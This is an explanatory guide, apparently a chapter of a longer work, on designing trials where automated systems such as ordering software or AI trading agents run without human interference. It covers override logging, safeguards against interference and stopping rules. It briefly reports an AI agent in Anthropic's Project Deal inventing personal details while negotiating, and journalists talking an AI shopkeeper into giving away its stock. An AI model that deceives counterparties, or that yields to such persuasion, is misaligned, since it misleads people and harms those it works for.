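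The last row supports using the untouched-cases result only to describe how the software does on orders that staff accept. The result is a poor basis for comparing two systems, because staff may accept different orders from each. ICH makes the same point about patients. Those who stop taking a new drug often differ from those who stop taking the old one, so comparing the two groups mixes the drugs' effects with differences between the patients. The European Medicines Agency text adds that leaving out some of a patient's measurements can damage the comparison much as leaving out the patient would, because the groups are no longer quite the ones that randomisation created.

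### Deciding what "without interventions" means

A hypothetical strategy must state its imagined condition precisely. ICH warns that "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication is unavailable or that the patient doesn't need it. Similarly, "if staff do not override" could mean that head office has locked the order screen or that the software has stopped placing odd orders. The system-alone result uses the first meaning, because the second describes better software than the one on trial.

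A designer can count different kinds of intervention in different ways. If a supplier recalls a batch of lasagne, somebody will have to cancel the order even after the chain has handed all its ordering to software, so it makes sense to count what actually happened. If a manager cuts an order of 90 because it looks too high, the chain should estimate what the full order would have earned. The designer should also write down how long each kind of intervention affects the system's decisions. A changed order affects later ones until the stock level returns to where it would have been, but an edit to the software's instructions affects everything it does from then on, so the chain is testing a different system after the edit.

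Deciding all this in advance is harder for the system-alone result than for the supervised one. According to *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), some practitioners think that only the treatment policy strategy can account for events nobody listed beforehand. If a manager enters a false stock count, the supervised result includes its effects even if the designer never anticipated it. To estimate the system-alone result, the designer has to anticipate the false count, detect it and adjust for it.

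Rare interventions may have little effect on the average result. If staff override 2% of orders and each override costs $1, as in the example, the average over all orders is two cents below the system-alone result. But if those interventions prevented the software's worst mistakes, the average could make a dangerous system look safe.

ICH notes that some effects can be estimated with few assumptions, while others need assumptions that are hard to justify. The supervised result usually needs few, because the chain can add up what happened. There are at least four ways to estimate the system-alone result, and each needs a different assumption.

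### Locking some shops at random

The most direct way is to choose at random which shops may override. In the example, shops where staff cannot override earn an average of $10.00 an order and shops where they can earn $9.80, so permission to override costs $0.20 an order. Staff with permission override 20% of orders, so each override costs an average of $0.20 ÷ 0.20 = $1. This matches the difference between the $4 the system would have earned on an overridden order and the $3 people did earn.

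The first figure is valid as long as the draw is fair, the lock works and shops don't affect one another. The second also requires that permission affects earnings only through overrides. If managers who are allowed to override also count the stockroom more carefully, dividing will wrongly attribute the benefit of better stock counts to the overrides. The $1 also includes any knock-on effects, such as an order that went badly because Monday's override left too little stock for Thursday.

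Locking individual orders at random can give misleading results, although it would need fewer shops because each one places thousands of orders. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) explain why in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They study algorithms that advise people, and compare showing the advice on randomly chosen decisions with showing it to randomly chosen people. Someone who has seen the advice on earlier decisions may treat the next one differently even if she gets no advice on it. They show that randomising decisions gives biased estimates if people come to rely on the algorithm too much, start ignoring its alerts or gradually learn when to trust it. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

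Locked orders could have the same effect. A manager who sees the software get several locked orders right may start leaving her open orders alone, so the open orders would no longer show what she does when she has full control. The chain should therefore lock whole shops rather than individual orders, which also keeps one order's effect on stock from distorting the comparison.

Wang and Baiocchi split the effect of advice into parts, and the effect of a lock can be split the same way. Suppose that in week ten, a shop locked for the first time earns $0.30 more per order than it would have with staff in control. This is the immediate effect. If the shop had been locked since week one, it would earn $0.10 less per order than a newly locked shop, perhaps because its manager has stopped reporting faulty stock counts. Wang and Baiocchi call this kind of difference a habituation effect. The overall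 effect of a continuous lock is $0.30 − $0.10 = $0.20 per order.

They also define a "skilling" effect, which is how people who lose the algorithm's help after getting used to it compare with people who never had it. For the chain, this means comparing managers who have just regained control after nine weeks of locks with managers who had control all along. This comparison directly tests Bainbridge's argument that people who only watch lose the skill to take over.

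Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring every part by keeping some people on the algorithm throughout and others off it throughout, while the rest start or stop at staggered dates. Splitting people into just two groups can measure the overall effect with a smaller sample, so a chain that only wants to know whether to keep overrides should use two groups. Staggered unlocking is worth adding if the chain might have to hand ordering back to its managers at short notice.

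Even a trial with only two groups may need many shops. If the standard deviation of average earnings per order across shops is $0.50, the chain needs about 100 shops in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $0.20 at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing each shop with its own results from before the trial can reduce that number.

The locked shops would be more informative if the order screen let their managers mark the orders they would have changed. The marks would not affect the orders. The chain would then see directly that the software earns $4 on the marked orders and $11.50 on the rest, figures it otherwise has to infer. Zalando's experiments achieved something similar by silently blocking managers' price changes. Managers who know that a mark does nothing may use it carelessly or not at all, so the chain should check that they mark about as many orders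 as managers in open shops change.

The $0.20 figure also applies only to this software and these staff. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, point out that people's response to a recommendation depends on the algorithm's whole pattern of recommendations. A manager will probably take a recommendation to hire someone less seriously if the algorithm recommends everybody. If an update makes the ordering software more cautious, staff may start overriding different orders, and the chain would have to measure the cost of permission again.

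### Setting limits on what is missing

A chain that has already run its trial without a locked group can still work out limits. Suppose that an order can't lose more than $10, which is what the goods cost, and can't earn more than $12, which is what it earns if everything sells. Then the average the system would have earned on the overridden orders must lie between −$10 and $12:

lowest system-alone result = 0.8 × $11.50 + 0.2 × (−$10) = $7.20

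highest system-alone result = 0.8 × $11.50 + 0.2 × $12 = $11.60

The width of this range is the override rate multiplied by the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, here 0.2 × $22 = $4.40. If staff had overridden only 2% of orders, the range would be $0.44 wide. Preventing overrides during the trial can therefore improve the result's precision more than any analysis afterwards.

This method assumes only that the limits are right and, as usual, that an override doesn't affect other orders. Because it assumes so little, it often can't answer the main question. The supervised result of $9.80 lies inside the range, so the chain can't tell whether its staff helped. But the calculation does show that the answer depends on how the software would have done on the overridden orders. The software alone beats the supervised arrangement if it would have averaged more than $3 on those orders.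 If the chain needs $9 an order to justify buying the software, an average of −$1 on them would be enough. People who know the shops can discuss whether those figures are plausible more easily than they can discuss the software as a whole.

The limits have to allow for rare large losses. If one of the cancelled orders was for 900 lasagnes, a floor of −$10 is too high. With a worst case of −$500, the range would be 0.02 × $512 = $10.24 wide even at a 2% override rate, which is too wide to be useful. The designer could set separate limits for each order based on its size and cost, so that one huge order does not widen the range for all the others.

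Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used limits of this kind to compare a person, an algorithm and the two together. Their data came from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which the review *Man and machine* (2026) describes as the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges' decisions. A judge decided whether to release arrested people on a promise to return or to require cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment produced a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it in only about half of them, chosen at random, and the algorithm never decided alone.

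The researchers could still learn a good deal about how the algorithm would have done alone. Where the algorithm and the judge agreed, they were right or wrong together. Where the algorithm recommended bail but the judge released the person, the researchers could see whether that person committed a new crime, and so which of the two was right. The only cases they could not settle were those in which the algorithm recommended release but the judge required bail. By Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, there were 70 of these among the 948 cases in which the judge saw the recommendation, or 7.4%. Each could count for or against the algorithm, so the range for the difference between the algorithm's error rate and the judge's is at most about 15 percentage points wide, before allowing for chance.

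In interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the Dane County trial, the algorithm's recommendations did not detectably improve the judge's decisions, and the algorithm alone would have required bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. The judge was preferable if an unnecessary bail requirement is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a new crime. Below that ratio, it was unclear from the data which was better. Angelova and colleagues found the opposite for most of the judges they studied, but with a different algorithm in a different place.

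### Replaying the moment of takeover

Developers of driverless cars often test them with a safety driver who can take over. When the driver brakes to avoid a cyclist, the developers can't observe whether the car would have braked by itself. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, by Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), describes how Waymo estimates what would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

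Waymo starts a simulation with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover and feeds the driving software the sensor data that the car recorded. It then compares the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users. If the paths overlap, there might have been a collision, but the other driver might also have reacted. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian who was not going to cross, but the safety driver took over and kept going. The car behind had no reason to brake, so its recorded path runs into the simulated car. In such cases Waymo replaces the recorded path with one from a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a crash.

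In 6.1 million miles with safety drivers and another 65,000 without them, Waymo counted 18 actual contacts, including minor ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Waymo's simulations added 29 that would probably have happened if the safety driver had not taken over, so counting only actual contacts would have missed most of the 47.

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Only a tiny fraction of takeovers had anything to do with safety, so this doesn't mean that the drivers nearly always overreacted. The replays do help to identify the few takeovers that mattered.

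The method assumes that the simulation is accurate, especially about how other people would have behaved. Waymo treats this accuracy as critical in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), and does not regard simulation alone as enough to decide whether a car is ready. Schwall and colleagues call their replays "informative, but not definitive" and acknowledge that later models might give different answers. They all worked for Waymo, and the models of human behaviour are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the 29 simulated contacts.

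They also replayed each takeover with the software version that was driving at the time, a choice other designers should copy. The newest version already incorporated lessons from those takeovers, so testing it on them would have inflated its results.

Replaying an order can be simpler than replaying traffic. Suppose the manager cut an order from 90 lasagnes to 50 and the shop sold 47 before the rest went out of date. Customers wanted 47, so an order for 90 would have left 43 to throw away. If all 50 had sold by Thursday, the chain would know only that customers wanted at least 50, and would have to estimate any further demand from similar weeks. The chain should also replay only a short period after each override, as Waymo does by simulating a few seconds, because a replay that runs for weeks would build each estimate on earlier ones.

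Small errors in replay have a limited effect on the result if overrides are rare. If the simulated earnings on overridden orders are $1 too high on average, the system-alone result in the example is too high by only $0.20.

### When some outcomes stay hidden

When a person overrides the system, no one can see how the system's own choice would have turned out. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Bail judges and banks face it too. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

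If reviewers receive cases roughly at random, differences between them can provide the missing information. Suppose the grocery chain assigns its orders by rota to three head-office planners, so that each sees a similar mix, and the planners override at different rates.

| Planner | Share of orders overridden | Earnings from untouched orders, averaged over all orders received |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $9.60 |
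| B | 20% | $9.20 |
| C | 30% | $8.80 |

Each extra ten percentage points of overrides lowers earnings by $0.40 per order received, so the orders that disappear would have earned $0.40 ÷ 0.10 = $4 each. Extending the line to zero overrides gives $10.00, the system-alone result, although every planner overrides some orders.

This estimate depends on the rota being close to random, and it fails if planner C gets all the Christmas orders. It also assumes that a planner affects the untouched orders only by choosing which ones to leave. Most importantly, the last step extrapolates beyond the data. If planner A overrides only the worst orders, on which the software would have earned nothing, the true system-alone result is $9.60. A chain can reduce this risk by including a planner who overrides very little, which shortens the extrapolation.

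Angelova and colleagues used the differences between lenient and strict bail judges in much the same way. Shop managers are less suitable for this method because nobody assigns them to shops at random. A manager who overrides often may work in a shop where demand is hard to predict.

A randomised trial can avoid some of this guesswork. Ben-Michael and colleagues wanted to know whether seeing the algorithm's recommendation made the judge impose unnecessary bail less often, although they could not tell when bail was unnecessary. Suppose 75 in every 100 arrested people would stay out of trouble if released. Randomisation makes that number about the same whether or not the judge sees the recommendation. If she releases 60 of the 75 with the recommendation and 57 without it, she has imposed unnecessary bail on 15 and 18 people respectively. The difference is 3, and it would still be 3 if the true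 number were 70 or 80, so the researchers didn't need to know that number.

This works for comparing a person with and without an algorithm's advice, because the trial included both arrangements. It can't replace a locked group for finding the exact system-alone result. It also assumes that the advice in one case doesn't change the judge's decisions in later ones. Wang and Baiocchi question this assumption, and Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first arrests to make it more plausible.

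### What to log for every intervention

Most of these methods require a record of what the software was about to do. If the order system replaces 90 with 50, the chain loses the 90, which is the most useful number in the trial. The log should therefore save the system's intended action before anyone can change it, along with four other things.

| What to log | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
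| Time | Tuesday of week three, 07:40 | Shows which later orders the intervention could have affected |
| Person | Manager of shop 14 | Allows comparisons between people who override often and rarely |
| Reason | Roadworks outside from Monday | Determines how the analysis should count the intervention |
| System's intended action | Order 90 lasagnes | Gives the replay its starting point and helps to set limits on the missing result |
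| What followed | Ordered 50, sold 47, threw away 3 | Supplies the supervised result and helps to estimate the missing one |

ICH asks for similar care in drug trials. If the analysis will treat an event differently according to its reason, size or timing, researchers have to define and record those details accurately. ICH lets them ignore details that could not affect the result, such as a single missed dose of a long-term medicine. The chain could decide in advance not to count a change from 60 lasagnes to 58 as an intervention in the analysis, but it should still log the change, in case a manager makes one every day.

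For a pause or an edited instruction, the log should include the start and end times and a copy of the settings before and after. To replay anything, the chain will also need the software version and the data the software was using at that moment, since someone may later correct the stock records. The chain should save the software's proposals even where staff never see them, as Wang and Baiocchi recommend for algorithms that run silently in the background.

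Staff should record the reason for an override when they make it, using a short list with room for a note. A manager who waits a week to explain why they cut the lasagne order already knows whether the lasagnes sold, and may remember the roadworks that prompted the cut only if it turned out to be right.

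## Keeping people from interfering during the trial

An intervention has already changed the trial by the time it reaches the log, so the chain will want as few interventions as possible. The table lists the six main safeguards it can choose from, ordered from weakest to strongest by how many ways a determined manager could still get around each one.

| Safeguard | Causes of intervention it answers | Main cost |
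|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to intervene | Habit; fear of blame for doing nothing | Almost nothing |
| A public written commitment | Reactions to a recent mistake or loss | Embarrassment may delay a justified halt |
| Delayed or combined results | Frequent checking; visible mistakes | Staff notice real faults later |
| Access held by someone with no stake in the outcome | The wish to decide; overconfidence; pay or reputation that depends on the result | That person's time, and slower repairs |
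| No override control | Every cause, but only for direct overrides | The system goes without what staff know |
| Parallel runs in which nobody knows which one counts | Any wish to rescue or favour the real run | Several times the running cost |

### How each safeguard works

Telling shop managers not to interfere leaves all the controls working, so, like Bainbridge's plant operators, they may take over when nobody senior is watching. The instruction is still worth giving because it changes who gets the blame. If head office states in writing that it is responsible for any losses during the trial, a manager with empty shelves can point to that statement when someone asks what she did about them.

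Before the first bad week, people can commit in writing not to interfere. The best evidence for such commitments comes from schemes with a lock or a penalty attached. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered 710 customers of a Philippine bank a savings account that they could not draw on until they reached a date or an amount of their own choosing. Only 28% opened one, but after a year average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in a control group. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered smokers an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. About 11% signed up, and smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who were not.

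Most people turned both offers down, so the chain should make signing a condition of taking part. The bank also held the money in both schemes, but only embarrassment would enforce a pledge on the staffroom wall. That embarrassment could also stop a manager from reporting a real fault.

Delaying results works on people who react to what they see, as participants in the investment experiments did. A manager could receive a waste total every fortnight instead of a daily list. Somebody still has to read the daily figures, but that can be someone who can't change orders.

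The fourth safeguard is to move the password to someone who gains nothing from the result. An engineer from the software supplier is a bad choice, and so is the director who proposed the trial. Managers can still phone this person and plead, so every request should be in writing, and the system should be halted only under a stopping rule.

Removing the override control, for example by making the order screen read-only, stops all direct overrides. But people can still enter false stock counts, and those who will give something up to keep control are likely to look for workarounds like this.

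People have less reason to interfere when several copies of the system run in parallel and they don't know which one is real. Suppose a trading firm runs four copies of a program, three of them with pretend money, and doesn't tell its staff which account is real. If a trader thinks she could save $200 by cancelling a trade, there is a one-in-four chance that the trade is real, so she would save $50 on average. She could cancel similar trades in all four accounts, but then four interventions would appear in the log. Hiding the real run also deters the trial's administrators, who are the hardest people to lock out.

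This suits trading better than groceries, because only one lasagne order can go to the supplier and the delivery reveals which one was sent. Zalando did the nearest equivalent in retail when it silently blocked its managers' price changes. People who don't know about a block have no reason to work around it, but a firm that wants to keep its staff's trust should at least tell them beforehand that some of their changes may not go through.

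Blinding can also reduce bias in judging results, which matters in a shop if staff decide which lasagnes count as spoiled. *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) pooled medical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. The assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. This finding is about how people judge results, not whether they interfere with them.

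### Anthropic's Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long market in which AI agents did all the buying and selling for 69 of its employees. Each volunteer first spent less than ten minutes telling Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what style (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Those answers became the instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. They could not ask their owners for advice or approval.

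Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Employees could watch one market of each kind. Only one of the four would lead to a real exchange of goods, and Anthropic did not reveal which until participants had completed a survey about all of them. The real one was the visible market in which everyone had Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

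Several features made interference difficult or pointless. The agents never asked for approval, so nobody was given a deal to reject. Employees gave their input in the interview, before trading began. An employee who saw her agent sell a bicycle too cheaply did not know whether she would have to hand it over, and employees could not see two of the markets at all. Anthropic paid out the budgets only after the experiment, adjusted for what each agent had bought and sold.

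Anthropic mentions no attempts to interfere. But every owner worked under the same restrictions, so the experiment cannot show which restrictions mattered or whether people would have interfered without them.

Keeping owners out meant they could not catch their agents' mistakes. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic points out that the interviews were short and that people could not steer their agents once trading started. Asking the man what he already had might have prevented the purchase. So might asking for his approval, but that would have turned the experiment into a test of agents supervised by their owners. Another agent invented details about moving house while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way outside an experiment.

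Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which employees' agents traded books, points to the same drawback. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented, and less because they traded badly.

Project Deal's results are of limited use for a chain of shops because the stakes were low, with a median price of $12 across the four markets. The participants were also volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, so they were probably more willing than most people to leave an AI alone. A shop manager whose bonus depends on waste has more reason to interfere.

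The survey responses are also incomplete. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it. Anthropic reports that 46% would pay for a similar service. If that means 24 of the 52 who finished, the share among all 69 could be from 35% to 59%, depending on how the other 17 would have answered.

### Satisfied with a worse agent

The two mixed markets tested whether people could tell they had a weaker agent. Anthropic estimates that people with the stronger model completed about two more deals, and that for the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The stronger model sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 in one market, while the weaker model sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

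Participants rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the fairest score. Among 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, 17 preferred their results with the stronger model and 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. That split could easily be due to chance, but with so few people, the true share who would prefer the stronger model's results could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so some of them may have noticed a difference.

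But satisfaction is a poor check on a system. The owner of the bicycle sees a sale at $38 and has no obvious reason to think that $65 was possible. Similarly, a shop manager can be pleased with software that orders too little, because she sees that little food is thrown away but doesn't see the customers who wanted lasagne and found none. The chain should ask managers how they feel about the trial, since unhappy ones are more likely to interfere, but it should judge the software on waste and lost sales.

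### Nof1's Alpha Arena

From 18 October to 3 November 2025, a start-up called Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which six large language models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the contest as having "zero human intervention". Every two or three minutes, a program sent each model the latest prices, trading volumes and indicators for six coins, along with the state of its account. The model replied with an order or a decision to hold, and the program passed any order to an exchange. All six models had the same instructions and no access to news.

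They traded contracts that let them bet on rising or falling prices with far more money than they had. At one point, Claude's account was worth about $12,300 and held a bitcoin position worth nearly $69,000, so a 1% fall in bitcoin's price would have cost it more than 5% of its money.

Four of the six models lost money. The table compares the final balances implied by the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* with those in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

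| Model | Balance from Protos | Balance from ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The two outlets report different final values for all four losing accounts, and they disagree about whether Grok or Gemini came fourth. A designer can avoid this by deciding beforehand when to take the final value and which record to take it from.

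Alpha Arena was unusually open about its trades. Outsiders could confirm each one in the exchange's records, and anyone could read the data that the models received. But Nof1 kept the standing instructions private, so outsiders could not check that they stayed the same throughout. This isn't evidence that anyone changed them, but it shows why someone without a stake should control access. Nof1 has a stake because its main business, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026), is a system that ordinary investors use to build trading agents. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) reports that the public could also bet on which model would win or lose. In such a contest, anyone who could change an account should have to promise not to bet.

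### What one account and 17 days can show

The standings depended heavily on when people looked. After two days, DeepSeek had $14,038 and Claude had $12,437, according to CCN's *Best AI for Crypto Profits?* (2025). On 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. A week later, Qwen was up 22% and DeepSeek 5%, while Claude had lost about a third or more of its stake. If the contest had ended on 27 October, many people would have concluded that language models could trade.

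Ross had been preparing to argue against that conclusion when prices turned. He simulated random trading in the same coins, with similar leverage and number of trades, and a random trader did as well as the best model in about 10% of cases. That figure makes the leader look more impressive than it was, because it was the best of six accounts. If six random traders were independent, the chance that at least one did that well would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Traders in the same coins tend to rise and fall together, so the real chance is probably lower, but still well above 10%.

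A short run can mislead in either direction. The trading program that earns an average of $50 a day with a standard deviation of $500 would lose money in about 34% of 17-day runs. A program that loses an average of $50 a day would make a profit just as often. The firm would need about 784 days of trading to have an 80% chance of telling the profitable program from one that breaks even, at the usual 5% significance level.

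Running several accounts per model would show how much of a result is luck. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, did this by replaying past US stock markets to six models in 91 runs. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the seed, the number that sets its random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In the most recent market, the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart. No model earned significantly more in any run than its exposure to the market and to common investing styles would explain.

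Those agents traded shares once a week without borrowing, so luck probably affected the results more in Alpha Arena. Nof1 reported that the rankings varied between runs and warned against naming a best model from a single season. A season in a live market happens only once, so nobody can rerun it with more accounts. In Project Swap, by contrast, Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

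Alpha Arena is better evidence about behaviour, because each model made thousands of decisions. Gemini made 238 trades and Claude made 38. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees and Gemini paid $1,331. Claude rarely bet on falling prices. Nof1 had seen the same tendency in trial runs before the launch, and Claude again bet mostly on rises in a later contest with shares. A designer can therefore learn from one account that a model trades too often or always favours bets in the same direction.

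That later contest also gives firmer evidence about profits. Eight models each entered four competitions, with $10,000 per competition and two weeks to trade US technology shares. ThinkAdvisor reports that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of their capital. The 32 results are not independent, since all the models traded the same kind of shares, but such a large loss is hard to attribute to bad luck alone. In May 2026, Nof1 was still preparing "season two", in which models would be able to search the web and take several steps before deciding. Its founder had earlier said the next season would test several prompts and several versions of each model in parallel, which would partly answer the objection about luck.

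### Interventions that staff do not count

A firm can change a trial's result while believing that nobody touched the system. This probably happens most often when someone edits the prompt, the written instructions that a language model works from. Nof1 found its models highly sensitive to seemingly trivial changes. Early versions of the prompt listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in the wrong order even though notes explained it. Other drafts used both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, and some models failed to reach a decision as a result. Nof1 rightly fixed both faults before the launch, because fixing them partway through would have started a different trial.

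Wang found that a one-line rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets cut the share of money that one model kept in stocks by 30.3 percentage points. It also reduced the portfolio's worst fall from a peak by 9.4 points. Adding such a rule after a bad week affects every later trade, even if the person who adds it calls it maintenance.

People can also change what a system does by talking to it. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal persuaded an AI shopkeeper in their newsroom to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). If an ordering agent reads messages from shops, a manager who writes "please go easy on the lasagne" is intervening, even without opening the order screen.

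Data repairs are harder to rule out because some are necessary. If a shop's stock record shows 200 lasagnes and the fridge holds 20, someone should correct it. But if staff look for faulty data only after a bad result, they may fix the errors that made the software look worse and miss those that made it look better. The chain should run the same checks every week, whatever the results.

Small choices about data can turn a loss into a profit. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a share after good company news and bet against it after bad news. When he matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned an average of 0.32% per trade. When he let it act only after each headline's publication time, it lost 0.07%. Many of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the first version was trading on news before it was published.

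Restarting after a bad run may be the most damaging habit, because each restart looks like a fair new test. Suppose a program has no skill and a 50% chance of making a profit in any run. If the firm allows itself up to three runs and stops at the first profitable one, it has an 87.5% chance of having a profit to report.

Leaving failures out of a published record has the same effect. *Auditing LLM Alpha-Factor Mining* (He, 2026) examined a project in which a language model proposed formulas for predicting share prices. The project's public catalogue of 1,837 formulas contained none that had failed on later data, but only because it excluded the failures. In a different, complete pool from the project, 252 of the 923 formulas that could be scored predicted in the wrong direction.

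The start and end dates need the same protection. A fund that held the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained 17.2% over Wang's 2020 period and lost 18.6% over his 2022 period, so a trading system that mostly holds shares will look good or bad depending on which year its owner picks. Similarly, a trial at the chain that begins just after Christmas avoids the hardest weeks for ordering.

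An owner who can end the trial early can choose the day when the results look best. Suppose a program has no skill, its daily results are independent, and a gain of any size is as likely as a loss of the same size. Over 17 days, it has about an 86% chance of being ahead at the close of at least one day, so an owner who may stop whenever the total looks good can usually report a profit. The chain should fix both dates before anyone sees a result. If a stopping rule halts the trial, it should count as halted, not as a shorter success.

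### Letting people adjust the system first

If people interfere because they want some say, giving them a say before the trial starts may help. People were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model when they could make slight changes, but they made those changes while using it, which a hands-off trial doesn't allow.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) comes closer to the chain's situation, and distinguishes control over a process from control over its outcome. Some participants chose the type of algorithm that would produce a model, and others chose which facts the model would use. Choosing the algorithm made people more willing to rely on the model, but choosing the facts did not. Even so, a manager who is willing to use a model at the start may not leave it alone for twelve weeks, and may want to adjust it again after a bad week.

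Project Deal let every participant shape an agent and then prevented them all from intervening. Some asked their agents to bargain hard, which Anthropic found had no detectable effect on whether their items sold or on what they paid as buyers. Their items did sell for about $6 more, almost entirely because of higher asking prices. So people may feel they have influence through choices that hardly affect the result, though a chain that deliberately offered managers meaningless choices would deserve their anger when they found out.

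It would be better for the chain to offer managers a real choice within limits. Before the trial starts, each manager could tell the software about roadworks and local events, and choose between two acceptable levels of spare stock. The chain would then freeze the settings. To test whether this reduces interference, the chain could give the choice to a random half of the shops and compare how often managers in each half ask for a pause or enter a false stock count. Shops that choose different settings are running slightly different systems, so the range should be no wider than the chain would allow in normal use.

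### A protocol for the trial

The designer can use this checklist to plan a hands-off trial, and a reader can use it to judge somebody else's.

Before the start:

- Write down the question, the main measure and how the analysis will count each kind of intervention.
- Fix the start date, the end date and the source of the final figures.
- Collect local facts and permitted adjustments from staff by a set deadline.
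- Freeze the software, its prompt and its settings, and give a dated copy to someone outside the project.
- List every route by which a person could affect the system, including stock counts, data feeds, messages, pauses and restarts. Close each route or log it.
- Make the override screen read-only, and give any remaining access to someone with no bonus, bet or reputation riding on the result.
- Write the stopping rules, and name the person who applies them.
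- Have managers and their superiors sign the commitment, and have head office accept responsibility for losses in writing.
- Rehearse for a week to find faults in the log and the lock, having announced beforehand that the week's results will not count.

During the trial:

- Show detailed results only to people who cannot change the system, and give everyone else totals at fixed intervals.
- Run the same data checks in good weeks and bad, and keep both the old and the corrected records.
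- Log every request to step in, including those the access holder refuses.
- If there are parallel runs, keep the real one secret from everybody who could affect it or who judges the results.

After the end:

- Settle which data to exclude before revealing which run was real.
- Report every run that anyone started, including rehearsals, restarts and halted runs.
- Report every intervention, and say how much the result depends on the way the analysis counts them.
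- Survey the staff, but judge the system on what it achieved.

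## Setting stopping rules and limits on unattended running

Even a trial meant to run without human interference should end if it goes badly enough. If the software misreads the calendar and orders almost nothing for a bank holiday weekend in all 30 of the chain's shops, nobody should let it do the same a week later. Without a stopping rule, someone has to decide on the day whether the results are bad enough to end the trial. A manager with empty shelves will want to halt at once, while the director who proposed the trial will want to give it another week. If the rule is written before any results arrive, neither can move the threshold. An analyst can also work out beforehand how often the rule would halt a good system through bad luck, which can't be done for a decision made on instinct.

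The rule should specify the measure, the record it comes from, the threshold, how often someone checks it and who acts. It should also specify what happens after a stop, because stopping can also cause harm. A halted trading program may leave large bets open, and a halted ordering program lets shelves run empty. The chain could reuse last year's orders for the same week until managers are ready to take over.

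### How large a loss to allow

Take the trading program that earns an average of μ = $50 a day with a standard deviation of σ = $500. The firm will halt it if its balance ever falls L dollars below the starting point. If the balance moves continuously as a random walk and the trial has no end date, the chance that this good program is eventually halted is:

chance of ever losing L = exp(−2μL/σ²)

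Here 2μ/σ² is 0.0004, so a limit of $2,500 gives exp(−1), or 37%. A bad program that loses $50 a day on average is certain to reach any limit L eventually, after L/50 days on average. The last two columns use the same approximation for a trial that ends after 60 trading days.

| Loss limit | Good program ever halted | Average time to halt the bad program | Good program halted within 60 days | Bad program halted within 60 days |
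|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 37% | 50 days | 28% | 76% |
| $5,000 | 13.5% | 100 days | 6% | 45% |
| $10,000 | 1.8% | 200 days | 0.1% | 6% |

The limit is meant to cap the damage from a bad program. A tight limit halts many good programs, while a loose one lets a bad program run for most of a year. In a 60-day trial, a bad program finishes more often than not even under the $5,000 limit, so finishing is weak evidence that a program is good.

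A firm that accepts a 5% chance of ever halting the good program needs a limit of about $7,500. If it can't afford to lose that much, it should make smaller trades rather than tighten the limit. Halving every trade halves both the average profit and the standard deviation, so a limit of about $3,750 then gives the same 5% chance of halting the good program.

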